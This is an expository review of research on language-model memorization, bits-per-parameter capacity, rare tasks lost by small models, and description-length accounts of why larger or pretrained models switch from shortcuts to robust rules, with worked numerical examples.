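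Tiwari and colleagues tested six sizes of OPT and three of LLaMA on training passages that ended in a four-token name or a 50-token suffix. Larger models had more extractable passages and more truly memorized ones, but the share of extractable passages that were truly memorized generally fell. For example, if extractable passages rose from 100 to 400 and truly memorized ones from 40 to 100, the share would fall from 40% to 25%. In the largest models, 55% to 90% of the extractable passages failed the new test, with the highest rates for names. Even in a set of passages that each occur only once in the training data, about 40% failed.

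The metric agrees reasonably well with a more direct one. For each of 50 passages, Tiwari and colleagues retrained a small GPT-2 model without the passage and measured how much less probable the passage became. The correlation between the two measures was 0.71.

The falling share is less certain than the rising counts. Each model has its own threshold for the ratio, set at the average for stock phrases such as "I look forward to hearing from you soon". A larger model probably completes such phrases more confidently, which could raise its threshold and lower the share that passes. Few of the 50-token suffixes passed, from 4 to 29 when the researchers varied the threshold across OPT sizes, so a few passages can shift the share.

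Cooper and colleagues' results suggest that predictability explains less of the recall of long passages than of names, which are much easier to guess. As a control, they tested Wikipedia passages written after OLMo 2's training data ended, and almost none were extractable at any model size. A model that could guess 50 tokens of an encyclopedia article from general knowledge would have reproduced more of them.

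### How much a parameter can hold

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured memorization in bits by comparing the trained model with a reference model, which represents the general knowledge that any good model of the language would have. If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 150, the trained model has memorized 50 bits about that passage. They call this unintended memorization.

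"How much do language models memorize?" measured the maximum amount a model can memorize by training small GPT-style models on random sequences, which have no general patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The models memorized small datasets completely. With larger datasets, the total memorized stopped rising at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters, for example, held about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the number of bits used to store each parameter raised capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used for memorization.

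Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, also found that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, but at 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. They trained on sequences of 100 random bits and counted a sequence as memorized when the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly. They note that the number of bits per parameter may depend on this threshold, the sequence length and the training settings, so it is less well established than the proportionality.

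Morris and colleagues then repeated their experiment with deduplicated web text. Small models memorized the text until the data exceeded their capacity. Then unintended memorization fell, and the models began to predict new text better. The researchers suggest that a model without room for every passage has to share information between passages, which leads it to learn general patterns. Test loss peaked when the amount of data was close to the model's capacity, which may explain the double descent that OpenAI described.

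When the training set was very small, the models could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. As the set grew, the share they could complete fell until it almost equalled the share for passages they had never trained on, so nearly all the remaining recall came from general prediction.

Large models have trained on far more text than they could store. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 3.6 gigabytes, but Morris and colleagues report that one such model trained on 7 terabytes of text. Spread evenly over that text, its capacity is about 0.002 bits per token. OLMo 2 still recalled some Wikipedia passages, and almost none that were absent from its training data. Repetition is a likely reason for the difference, since Morris and colleagues removed duplicates and Carlini and colleagues found that recall rises with the number of copies.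 A model can therefore store many passages that appear often in its training text, even without room for the average passage.

### Why larger models memorize faster

Larger models also need fewer repetitions to memorize a text. This may be partly because they understand language better and have less left to store. But that can't be the only reason, because Nguyen and colleagues found the same effect with their random bits, which have no structure to understand.

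Nguyen and colleagues used 100,000 sequences and showed the one ranked k with a frequency proportional to 1/k. In 12-layer models, the number of showings needed to memorize a sequence fell roughly as 1/k⁰·⁷, so the sequence ranked 1,000th needed less than 1% as many as the most common one. The models memorized rarer sequences later in training, after they had already memorized others. Nguyen and colleagues call this growing ability to memorize from fewer showings meta-memorization. The exponent was the same at all model sizes, but the trend extended to rarer sequences in larger models.

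They tested the explanation by replacing all the sequences partway through training. Accuracy dropped to chance and then recovered faster than it had risen at the start, especially in larger models. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new sequences after a single exposure.

In their account, the attention layers learn a general way to identify a sequence from its first bits, and the feed-forward layers store what comes next. When they put the old feed-forward layers back into a model that had forgotten the original sequences, it recalled some of them. A larger model can pass more information from the attention layers to the feed-forward layers, which would explain why it memorizes faster.

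### Does more recall mean a weaker simplicity bias?

Random bits give the clearest reason to doubt that growing recall shows a weakening simplicity bias. No short rule predicts them, so a network that memorizes them is not doing so in place of learning a simpler rule. Larger networks still memorize more of them, and faster, so recall can grow with size simply because larger networks have more capacity.

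A preference for short descriptions can produce memorization. Suppose a model needs 150 bits to encode a passage using only its general knowledge of English, and the passage appears 100 times in the training data. Encoding all the copies this way takes 15,000 bits. Storing the passage takes about 150 bits once, plus a little to recognize where it starts. The shortest total description therefore includes the memorized passage. If the passage appears only once, storing it saves nothing, so this argument cannot explain recall of unique passages.

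Ordinary training does not penalize a network for storing more information, so a model with unused capacity can reduce its training loss by memorizing unique passages as well as learning simple rules. On a fixed dataset, a larger model has more unused capacity and so memorizes more, even if its bias toward simple rules is as strong as a smaller model's. The results of Morris and colleagues suggest that this effect shrinks once the data far exceed the model's capacity.

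Better prediction raises recall without any storage, as with "John Doe", and it also reduces the storage that other passages need. If a larger model needs only 100 bits per passage where a smaller one needs 150, the same capacity holds 50% more passages. A larger model that has learned more general patterns may therefore reproduce more text of both kinds, the text it can predict without storage and the text it has to store.

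A language model could memorize a sentence that breaks a surface rule and still apply the rule to new sentences, just as networks could memorize the mismatched birds in Waterbirds and keep using the background. If a rare example belongs to a task with its own rule, learning it can also help with new cases. The number of passages a model recalls doesn't show which of these happened.

A more direct test compares recall of simple and complex texts at several sizes. Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, did this for GPT-Neo models with about 0.1 to 6 billion parameters. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which a text's word representations vary. A boilerplate privacy notice had a dimension of 2.08, and a description of a lakeside town had one of 9.07. Arnold sorted the texts by how often they occurred in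 the training data:

| Copies in training data | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | Recall falls with complexity | Recall falls with complexity |
| 10 to 100 | Recall rises slightly with complexity | Recall falls with complexity, but less steeply |
| 100 to 1,000 | Almost no effect of complexity | Almost no effect of complexity |

In the middle group, only the larger models recalled simple texts more readily than complex ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if simplicity bias weakened with size. Arnold suggests that smaller models memorize complex texts because they cannot compress them. However, he counted only exact copies, and boilerplate probably has many near copies that make it easier to recall. He also measured dimension with BERT, so a text that is complex by this measure may not have high Kolmogorov complexity.

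Another measure gives a different result. In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied eight sizes of Pythia and found that about 79% of the memorized samples had low redundancy, meaning that few of their words are predictable from the rest. Yet the paper concludes that more redundant text is easier to memorize, which is hard to reconcile with that figure.

Nguyen and colleagues propose extending their experiments from random bits to sequences with a controlled amount of structure. Researchers could then vary how much of the data follows a simple rule and how much must be memorized, and see how models of different sizes divide their capacity between learning the rule and memorizing the rest.

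## Rare tasks inserted into pretraining data: why small models lose them

Larger language models reproduce more rare text than smaller ones and also learn some rare skills that smaller ones never pick up. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, argue that small models can fail at such skills even when they have enough parameters to learn them. In their account, the common tasks in the training data use up a small model's capacity and undo what it learns from rare examples. They support this with a scaling-law argument, a mathematical model, and language models they pretrained on text with artificial tasks mixed in.

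### Loss that more data cannot remove

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. A widely used one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = L₀ + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss on new text, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. With unlimited data the last term disappears but A/Nᵅ remains, so each model size has a minimum loss that more data can't reduce.

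In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), α and β are both about 0.353, and for one large computing budget the best choice is 70 billion parameters and 1.37 trillion tokens. Each of the two terms then adds about 0.078, so the model's loss is 0.156 above the unavoidable loss. A model with 35 billion parameters has a floor of about 0.100, so it could catch up by training on roughly 2.5 times as many tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters has a floor of 0.176, so it could never catch up. With these constants, a model that balances size and data optimally gets below the floor of any model less than about a seventh of its size.

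Huang and colleagues base the argument on the loss falling faster with size under unlimited data (an exponent of 0.46) than under a limited computing budget (0.34). By the formula, though, the avoidable part of the loss falls at the same rate in both cases, because the best balance keeps the two terms in a fixed ratio. The argument works without different rates if the difference in size is large enough.

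Extrapolating the formula to unlimited data is less certain. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to small training runs and used it to predict larger ones. The predictions got worse as the difference in computing power grew. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such power laws need not hold indefinitely. The formula also doesn't show which parts of the data a small model fails to learn, so they studied a setting where they could work this out exactly.

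### Keeping the features with the largest utility

Their network takes in 1,024 numbers and compresses them into N numbers, where N is the network's width. A separate output layer for each task then computes the answer from those N numbers. The tasks share the compressing layer, but each one depends on its own directions in the input, which serve as its features. A feature's strength, λ, is the amount of the answer's variation that depends on it, and its utility is the task's frequency, π, times its strength:

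u = π × λ

Huang and colleagues prove that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the largest utility. Each feature it keeps lowers the average loss by that feature's utility.

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and both have features with strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. A network gains these features as its width increases:

| Width | Feature added | Utility |
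|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, strength 1 | 0.950 |
| 2 | Common task, strength 1/4 | 0.238 |
| 3 | Common task, strength 1/9 | 0.106 |
| 4 | Common task, strength 1/16 | 0.059 |
| 5 | Rare task, strength 1 | 0.050 |
| 6 | Common task, strength 1/25 | 0.038 |

The rare task's best feature enters at width 5, after the common task's fourth feature and before its fifth. The rare task's second feature, with a utility of 0.0125, enters only at width 10. A network of width 4 therefore learns nothing about the rare task in this mixture, although a network of the same size trained on the rare task alone would capture about 87% of its signal. Raising the rare task's share of the data to 12% would let its best feature enter at width 3.

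Huang and colleagues tested the ranking on mixtures of 32 tasks. In the simplest version, each task had a single feature, so a network of width N should learn exactly the N most frequent tasks. The trained networks matched this prediction almost perfectly. With several features per task, the measured losses also agreed closely with the predicted ones. Training ten times longer, for a million steps, did not help the narrow networks with the tasks they had missed.

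In this setting, a task is more complex when its feature strengths fall off more slowly, because solving it then takes more features. Huang and colleagues also varied complexity, giving the most frequent task the fastest decline and the rarest the slowest. In the widest range they tried, the simplest task needed 2 features to cover 90% of its signal and the most complex needed 12. The utility ranking still predicted the losses, but frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning. Models learned the third feature of the most complex task before some weaker features of more frequent tasks, because a slow decline makes each later feature stronger. A complex task therefore takes more width to learn completely, but its first features are not at a disadvantage.

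### Updating and forgetting

The ranking describes where training ends up. To explain how a narrow network loses a rare task along the way, Huang and colleagues analyse a network with one hidden unit and two tasks that pull its weights in directions at right angles to each other. A rare example turns the unit by a small angle, θ₀, away from the common task's direction. After G updates from common examples with learning rate η, the remaining angle is about

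θ₀ × e^(−2ηG)

With a learning rate of 0.01, about 82% of the rare example's effect remains after 10 common updates and 14% after 100. If the next rare example arrives after more than 100 common updates, the unit starts almost from scratch. Huang and colleagues call this an update-and-forget loop.

A wider network escapes the loop because common tasks push on the weights only through the part of their signal that the network has not yet captured. Huang and colleagues prove that

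size of the common tasks' combined update ≤ 2√(u₁ × R)

where u₁ is the largest utility of any common feature and R is the common tasks' remaining loss, weighted by frequency. Cutting R to a quarter halves this upper limit. A rare feature can stay in the network if its utility exceeds that of the weakest common feature it would displace. At width 4 in the example above, that common feature has a utility of 0.059, so common updates push the rare feature (0.050) out again. At width 5, the weakest common feature has a utility of only 0.038, so the rare one takes its place and stays.

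In gradient starvation, weak gradients from well-learned examples keep a network from learning a complex feature. With a rare task, which has its own examples, weak gradients from the common tasks help the network keep what it learned from the rare ones.

To separate forgetting from rarity, Huang and colleagues changed the spacing of the rare examples without changing their overall frequency. They withheld a rare task for G steps, then put G steps' worth of its examples into one batch. For a task that makes up 0.06% of the data, with batches of 512, this means about 20 rare examples every 64 steps or about 400 every 1,280 steps.

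When the gaps between batches containing the rare task were longest, the task's signal in narrow networks rose briefly after each batch and then fell almost to zero. Wide networks kept more of the signal and built on it with the next batch. Longer gaps reduced the final signal at every width, much more steeply in narrow networks, but hardly affected the frequent tasks. In the runs that varied complexity, a medium-width network learned the task with the lowest total utility only when the gaps were short. The utility ranking alone does not predict this, because it depends on overall frequency and not on spacing, so the result is good evidence that forgetting plays a part in addition to limited capacity.

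In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026) found a related limit in fine-tuning. They pretrained small language models on English and Spanish text, then fine-tuned them on Spanish only. Adding text the model had generated to the fine-tuning data nearly eliminated forgetting, unless pretraining had already filled most of the model's capacity. A model close to its capacity could not learn more without losing some of what it knew.

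The tasks in the mathematical setting have no features in common, but a rare task in real text probably shares many features with common tasks, which could help small models. For example, a small language model that already represents numbers for everyday arithmetic could reuse that representation for a rare numerical task.

### Two artificial tasks in OLMo's pretraining text

Huang and colleagues then pretrained OLMo language models of five sizes, labeled 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens. All sizes received the same text in the same order. The models differed mainly in width, from 64 numbers per internal representation in the smallest to 4,096 in the largest.

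They inserted two tasks that are unlikely to occur in ordinary text. For each task, they picked 100 random tokens and secretly gave each one a value from 0 to 99. An example consists of two of these tokens and a label:

- In the comparison task, the label is one of two further tokens, which indicate whether the first value is smaller than the second.
- In the modular addition task, the label is the token whose value is the sum of the two values, with 100 subtracted if the sum is 100 or more. Values of 70 and 45 give 15.

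Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, half used for training and half for testing. A model that only memorizes the training pairs cannot answer the others, so accuracy on the test pairs shows whether a model has worked out the hidden values.

The frequency of inserted examples ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, or roughly from 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. At the lowest rate, a full run of 50,000 batches contains about 5,000 inserted examples, so each training pair appears about once on average. Huang and colleagues compared the comparison task with two tasks that occur naturally in the same text, including completing "it has increased from 40 to" with a larger number. Models learned the more frequent tasks first.

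Larger models learned the rarer tasks much better than smaller models did, as measured by training loss and accuracy on unseen pairs. According to The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills*, almost all the successes occurred in larger models and at higher frequencies. Larger models can therefore learn tasks that appear less often, but they still need repeated examples. In modular addition, only larger models with frequent examples showed grokking, in which a model first memorizes its training examples and later, often suddenly, learns the general rule.

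Huang and colleagues tested whether larger models simply learn faster, in which case smaller ones would catch up with more training. They plotted each model's loss on the comparison task against its loss on ordinary text as training went on. When the inserted examples made up between 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the data, all the model sizes followed roughly the same curve, so size only made learning more efficient. At 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, or one example per batch, the smaller models left the shared curve one after another, and their task loss levelled off at different values. Larger models also had lower task loss at this frequency when every model used the same total computation.

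Spacing mattered here too. When Huang and colleagues inserted the comparison examples in groups every 50 or 100 batches instead of evenly, the final task loss was higher, even though the overall frequency was the same. Shorter gaps between groups made almost no difference.

### Gradients in the 20-million and 1-billion models

They also looked for interference directly by comparing gradients in three of the models. Every 100 batches, they inserted 100 comparison examples. They then measured the cosine similarity between each batch's gradient and the direction that would most improve the comparison task. They used only the neurons in the first feed-forward layer that responded most to that task. A cosine similarity of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

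| Model | Gradient from | Similarity to the task's direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | Whole batch, when it contained the task | 0.08 ± 0.02 |
| 1 billion parameters | Ordinary text only | 0.00008 ± 0.02 |
| 20 million parameters | Ordinary text only | 0.10 ± 0.09 |

In the 1-billion-parameter model, updates from ordinary text had little similarity to the task's direction, and the signal appeared when a batch contained task examples. In the 20-million-parameter model, the whole batch's similarity to that direction swung widely whether or not the batch contained the task, and most of it came from ordinary text. Huang and colleagues interpret this as random collisions between the language-modelling updates and the task.

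The similarity of 0.10 is positive, so on average ordinary text pushes the neurons towards solving the task. The evidence for interference is the large variation from batch to batch. Chance would produce some of that variation in a smaller model. Two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.07 in 192 dimensions and 0.02 in 2,048, the widths of the two models. This comparison is rough because the gradients cover many neurons, but it suggests that a narrow network has fewer directions in which to keep tasks apart. The measurements also compare only the directions of the gradients, not their sizes, so they do not show how much of the task each update erased.

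### How far the OLMo results reach

Huang and colleagues varied complexity systematically only in the synthetic setting, because they considered the complexity of a natural task hard to define. They report in their abstract that only the larger OLMo models learned "the infrequent and complex tasks", but their evidence about complexity in those models is a suggestive contrast between comparison and modular addition. To compare task features across model sizes, they used a frequency of 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ for comparison and 7.8 × 10⁻³ for addition, probably because addition was much harder to learn.

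Two artificial tasks also cannot represent the variety of rare skills in real text. Both have an exact rule and fixed three-token examples, unlike a rare dialect or an obscure legal doctrine. Huang and colleagues did not test much larger models, models trained far beyond the usual point, or tasks with more extreme frequencies. They see their explanation as complementing others, such as limits on what a small network can represent.

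The training setup may also have influenced the comparison. Models of every size started with the same learning rate, as in Pham and colleagues' comparisons of ResNets, and the rate of forgetting in the one-unit example depends directly on the learning rate. The smallest model differed from the others in depth as well as width, with 8 layers instead of 16.

### In what sense the small model has the stronger simplicity bias

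A small model trained on a mixture of tasks learns a function with fewer features than a larger model does, and it leaves out rare tasks that it could have learned if trained on them alone. If simplicity bias means how simple the learned function is, the small model has the stronger bias. In the two-task example, the network of width 4 uses only the common task's features, while wider networks also use the rare task's.

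However, in this account the utility ranking is the same at every width, and a wider network learns features further down the list, so the small model does not have a stronger simplicity bias. The solution the narrow network misses would have a lower loss but needs more width, so this is not a case of two solutions that fit equally well. The narrow network also doesn't consistently drop the complicated parts. At width 4, it keeps a minor fourth feature of the common task and loses the rare task's main feature, which would be the simplest thing to learn about that task.

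On the inserted comparison task, the larger models found the more compact solution, which was to learn the hidden order of the 100 tokens instead of memorizing the labels of the 5,000 training pairs. The order takes about 525 bits to state, while the labels take about 5,000. In a model that had learned the task, Huang and colleagues found this order along a single direction in the first layer's representations. When they replaced one token's position along that direction with another token's, the model's answer changed as the hidden order predicts 96% of the time.

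## How a larger model can rely less on shortcuts and still prefer simpler hypotheses

Larger pretrained networks often do better on examples where a shortcut fails, yet larger language models also give simple number sequences more probability. These findings conflict only if a preference for simple rules always favours shortcuts. Marty and colleagues propose that the rule a learner prefers also depends on how much data it has and what it already knows.

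### The switching point

Marty and colleagues describe an ideal learner that pays for a rule once and for the rule's errors on every example. With N training examples, it picks the rule p with the smallest value of

L(p) + N × D(p)

L(p) is the number of bits the learner needs to state the rule. D(p) is how many more bits per label the rule needs, on average, than a predictor that knows the true probability of every label. The bits that predictor needs are the same for every rule, so they don't affect the choice.

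A shortcut usually has a low L and a high D, while a robust rule, one that uses the core feature, has a higher L and a lower D. The learner switches between them when the two totals are equal, which happens at

N* = (L_robust − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_robust)

Suppose the shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 excess bits per label, while the robust rule takes 2,100 bits and leaves 0.1. A learner that minimizes total description length switches to the robust rule at 2,000 / 0.4 = 5,000 examples. If pretraining shortens the description of the robust rule to 500 bits, the learner switches at 400 / 0.4 = 1,000 examples. The table gives the total description length in bits.

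| Training examples | Shortcut | Robust rule, untrained learner | Robust rule, pretrained learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 350 | 2,150 | 550 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 2,200 | 600 |
| 3,000 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 2,600 | 2,600 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 5,100 | 3,100 | 1,500 |

With 3,000 examples, the untrained learner uses the shortcut and the pretrained one uses the robust rule. Both choose the shortest total description, so they prefer short descriptions equally.

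The preference could even be stronger in the pretrained learner. Multiplying L(p) by a number λ changes how much each bit of a rule counts. If λ is 2 for the pretrained learner, it switches after 2,000 examples instead of 1,000, still well before the untrained learner, which switches after 5,000. A larger pretrained model could therefore prefer simple rules more strongly and still give up a shortcut sooner.

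When the training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut, both rules fit equally well, so D is the same for both. The learner then picks the simpler rule, however many examples it has. This fits the OLMo-2 experiments, where the fine-tuning data had no exceptions and the largest model relied on sentence patterns about as much as the smallest. RoBERTa-base sometimes followed a grammatical rule even when its training data had no exceptions, which is also consistent with this account if pretraining had made that rule about as simple for the model as the surface rule.

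### The test on coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested the formula on small networks that had to decide whether a handwritten digit was below 5. The pictures came from two environments. In the first, low digits were green and high digits red, and in the second the colours were reversed. When 75% of the pictures came from the first environment, colour matched the label 75% of the time. Encoding the labels from colour alone then takes about 0.81 more bits per label than encoding them from the digit's shape, which determined the label exactly. As predicted, networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had many.

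To estimate L for a feature, they shuffled everything else in the pictures and measured how quickly a network learned from that feature alone. Their method, prequential coding, encodes each new label with a network trained on the earlier ones. The estimate of L is the network's total loss in excess of the level it finally settles at. Suppose the loss is 1 bit per label over the first 100 examples, 0.5 bits over the next 900, and 0.1 bits from then on. Then L is 100 × 0.9 + 900 × 0.4 = 450 bits. By this measure, a simple rule is one that the network learns from few examples.

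They compared the predicted switching point with the number of examples at which shuffling one feature began to hurt accuracy more than shuffling the other. Across all configurations, the correlation was 0.976. The plotted points also lie close to the line where prediction equals observation, which a high correlation alone doesn't guarantee, because every prediction could be off by the same factor. The networks changed gradually around the switching point and used both features for a while, whereas the ideal learner jumps from one to the other.

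Marty and colleagues measured L by learning speed, and gradient starvation would also lead a network to rely on whichever feature it learns fastest, so the result is less surprising than it sounds. The prediction isn't circular, though, because they measured each feature by itself and then predicted what networks would do when the features competed.

### When more data makes the rule less robust

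Adding data does not keep improving robustness. In a second set of experiments, 15% of the labels were wrong, so the digit's shape could predict at most 85% of them. Marty and colleagues also drew a watermark in the last column of pixels, chosen from a separate bank of up to 100 random patterns for each environment. Colour alone was useless because the environments were equally common, but the watermark identified the environment, which determined how colour related to the label. A network that memorized all the patterns could therefore predict every label, including the wrong ones.

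Networks relied most on the digit's shape at intermediate amounts of data, and with more data they switched to the watermarks. A network that relies on the watermarks would fail in a new environment with different watermarks. Larger sets of patterns delayed the switch because the network had more to memorize.

If the earlier example also includes a complex rule like this, which takes 10,100 bits to describe and has no excess bits per label, that rule's total becomes shorter than the robust rule's after 8,000 / 0.1 = 80,000 examples. The robust rule then has the shortest total only between 5,000 and 80,000 examples. If the complex rule took less than 2,600 bits to describe, the robust rule would never have the shortest total.

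Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the amount of training data can therefore protect robustness. They also suggest that pretraining lets models learn complex rules from less data, which could include unreliable rules. If pretraining shortened the robust rule to 500 bits and the complex unreliable one to 2,500, the robust range would run from 1,000 to 20,000 examples, starting and ending earlier than it would without pretraining. The net effect on shortcut reliance depends on which features pretraining lets the model encode in fewer bits.

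### Simplicity relative to the learner

The same rule can have a different L for different learners. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) treats a measure of complexity as a "description language", which assigns a code length to every possible predictor. One such language gives a network a code length equal to its number of parameters times the bits per parameter.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object also depends on the programming language, but changing the language shifts it by at most the length of a program that translates between the two. For a pretrained network, the translation program would have to contain what the network learned. A billion parameters at 16 bits each take up 16 billion bits, so this bound is far too loose to determine whether a rule takes 500 bits or 2,100 to describe.

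Pretraining can also make complex rules harder to adopt. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), one group of networks first learned a task whose answer depended on a single feature, and another learned a task whose answer depended on a combination of two. The first group's internal representations varied along about 1.1 directions on average, and the second's along about 2.9. Pretraining on the one-feature task strengthened the networks' simplicity bias in a later task that mixed a rule with exceptions. So what a learner finds simple depends on what it learned before, as the account requires, but more pretraining doesn't necessarily favour the more complicated rule.

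### Do larger models need fewer bits for a new task?

The formula has no term for the number of parameters, so size can matter only by changing L or the rules a network can represent. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) measured how much of a pretrained model has to change for it to learn a new task. Their results give some evidence that size changes L.

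They let the weights move only along d randomly chosen directions and looked for the smallest d that reached 90% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. They interpret this number, the intrinsic dimension, as the description length of the task given the pretrained model. The table shows their estimates for judging whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC) and whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP).

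| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-large | 207 | 774 |

Models from several other families showed the same general trend towards lower dimensions with more parameters. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained RoBERTa-base from scratch and found that the dimension of six tasks kept falling as pretraining continued. This separates the effect of more pretraining from the effect of size. The comparison of sizes is less clean because the models had different pretraining, and training many sizes of RoBERTa in the same way would have taken too much compute. The size comparison also depends somewhat on the method. With a simpler version that ignores the network's layers, BERT-large needed more directions than BERT-base on MRPC (2,493 against 1,861).

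The description length depends on the number of bits per parameter as well as the number of directions. At 32 bits each, RoBERTa-large's 207 parameters would take about 6,600 bits, while listing the yes-or-no labels for MRPC's training examples would take only about 3,700, one bit per example. The parameters save space over the list only if each needs fewer than about 18 bits.

*Optimal Representation Size* (2026) uses a theoretical model to explain why low dimension could help. In this model, the most compressed representations give the best results when pretraining data are plentiful and examples of the new task are scarce.

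None of this shows that larger models prefer the core feature. A model could need fewer parameters for a paraphrase task because shortcuts such as word overlap have become simpler for it to use. The switching point depends on the difference in complexity between the two rules, so an experiment has to measure both.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, fine-tuned language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, on 20 datasets in which a surface feature correlated with the grammatical one. For each dataset, they estimated the description length of each feature from how quickly the model learned to detect it. They then raised the share of exceptions to the surface feature until the model made almost no errors. The easier the grammatical feature was to learn relative to the surface feature, the fewer exceptions the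 model needed to reach that point. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2.

When the grammatical feature was the easier one, T5 followed it even with no exceptions, as the formula predicts for two rules that fit equally well. Lovering and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on sequences of ten numbers, where the shortcut was the presence of the number 2. The network dropped the shortcut once 0.1% of the examples were exceptions if the core feature was the presence of the number 1. When the core feature was instead that the first and last numbers matched, its description length was about 1,000 times the shortcut's, and the network still failed when a large share of the examples were exceptions.

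These results are the closest existing test of the claim about pretraining, but they compare different features within a model rather than the same feature before and after pretraining. Lovering and colleagues also note that they did not establish causation.

*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) complicates the claim. It trained small classifiers to detect linguistic features from the internal representations of RoBERTa models pretrained on different amounts of text. More pretraining shortened the part of the code that describes the labels, but the part that describes the classifier was usually shortest for models without any pretraining, probably because a classifier that learns almost nothing takes few bits to describe. L is therefore informative only alongside D. A lower L shows that pretraining made a robust rule simpler to describe if the network reaches the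 same accuracy, but not if it stops at a cruder rule.

### Wilson's soft preference for simplicity

Wilson argues more generally that a model can be flexible and still prefer simple solutions. He distinguishes restriction biases, which rule out some functions, from soft inductive biases, which make some functions less preferred. A convolutional network has a restriction bias because its design forces it to apply the same filters everywhere in an image. A softer approach uses a network without this restriction and penalizes it for treating different parts of the image differently. The network can then learn to treat all parts the same way when the data support that, and differently when they don't.

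His polynomial example shows how a fixed soft preference responds to data. He fitted three polynomials to problems of different complexity: one of order 2, one of order 15, and one of order 15 with larger penalties on the higher powers. The penalized polynomial matched or beat the others on every problem and at every amount of data. The penalty was the same throughout, just as L is the same at every N in Marty and colleagues' account.

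Wilson uses a mathematical guarantee to explain why such models can predict new data well. For error rates, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here n is the number of training examples and K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the learned function, given the network's architecture. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the error of a 2,100-bit function is at most 27 percentage points above its training error. The margin is 13 points for a 500-bit function and 6 points for a 100-bit function. The formula does not depend on the number of functions the network could have learned.

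The guarantee covers only new data from the same source as the training data. In the running example, the 100-bit shortcut gets a tighter guarantee than the robust rule, even though it fails when conditions change. Wilson's argument explains why large networks can generalize, but a preference for compressible functions does not by itself protect them from shortcuts.

Wilson also holds that larger models have a stronger simplicity bias, which the experiments on number sequences support only partly. His explanation is based on flat solutions, where the weights can change somewhat without raising the loss much. Flat solutions usually take less information to store, and he argues that adding parameters greatly increases the share of weight settings that are flat. He still calls the reason for the stronger bias an open question. The compression account doesn't depend on larger models having a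 stronger bias, because a shorter description of the robust rule is enough to move the switching point.

### Wider networks may penalize complexity less

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports a competing result from small transformers of different widths, trained from random weights. The transformers learned from a fixed collection of tasks, such as estimating the mix of coloured balls in an urn. They could memorize the urns in the training data or learn a general method that works for any urn. Memorizing gives a lower training loss, but describing all the urns takes more bits than describing the general method.

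Their formula also trades fit against complexity. The log-odds that a transformer memorizes are

γ × N^(1−α) × (loss advantage of memorizing) − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the number of training steps, and K_M and K_G are the compressed sizes of the memorizing and general solutions. Wurgaft and colleagues set the constants α, β and γ by fitting the formula to the transformers' predictions. With only these three constants, the formula matched the transformers' behaviour very closely, including in training runs not used for fitting.

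Wider transformers memorized more, and the fitted β fell exponentially with width. If the memorizing solution takes 10,000 bits and the general one takes 1,000, K_M^β exceeds K_G^β by about 68 when β is 0.5 but by only about 24 when β is 0.4. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that "larger models penalize complexity less". If so, the preference for simple hypotheses weakens with size, at least in these small networks.

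The same result could mean that the wider transformers were able to store the urns more easily. Wurgaft and colleagues introduced β to translate the size of a compressed program into how difficult it is for a transformer to carry out, so a lower β may reflect less difficulty rather than a weaker preference for simplicity. In the notation used earlier, they observe only the product λ × L, and a drop in either factor gives the same behaviour.

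The two formulas make different predictions about data. In the formula of Marty and colleagues, doubling the difference in complexity between two rules doubles the amount of data needed for the switch. In the other, evidence grows more slowly than N, so the number of training steps needed grows faster than the complexity difference. If α were 0.5, doubling that difference would quadruple the number of steps. N counts distinct examples in the first formula and training steps in the second, but an experiment that varied both could show which formula fits better.

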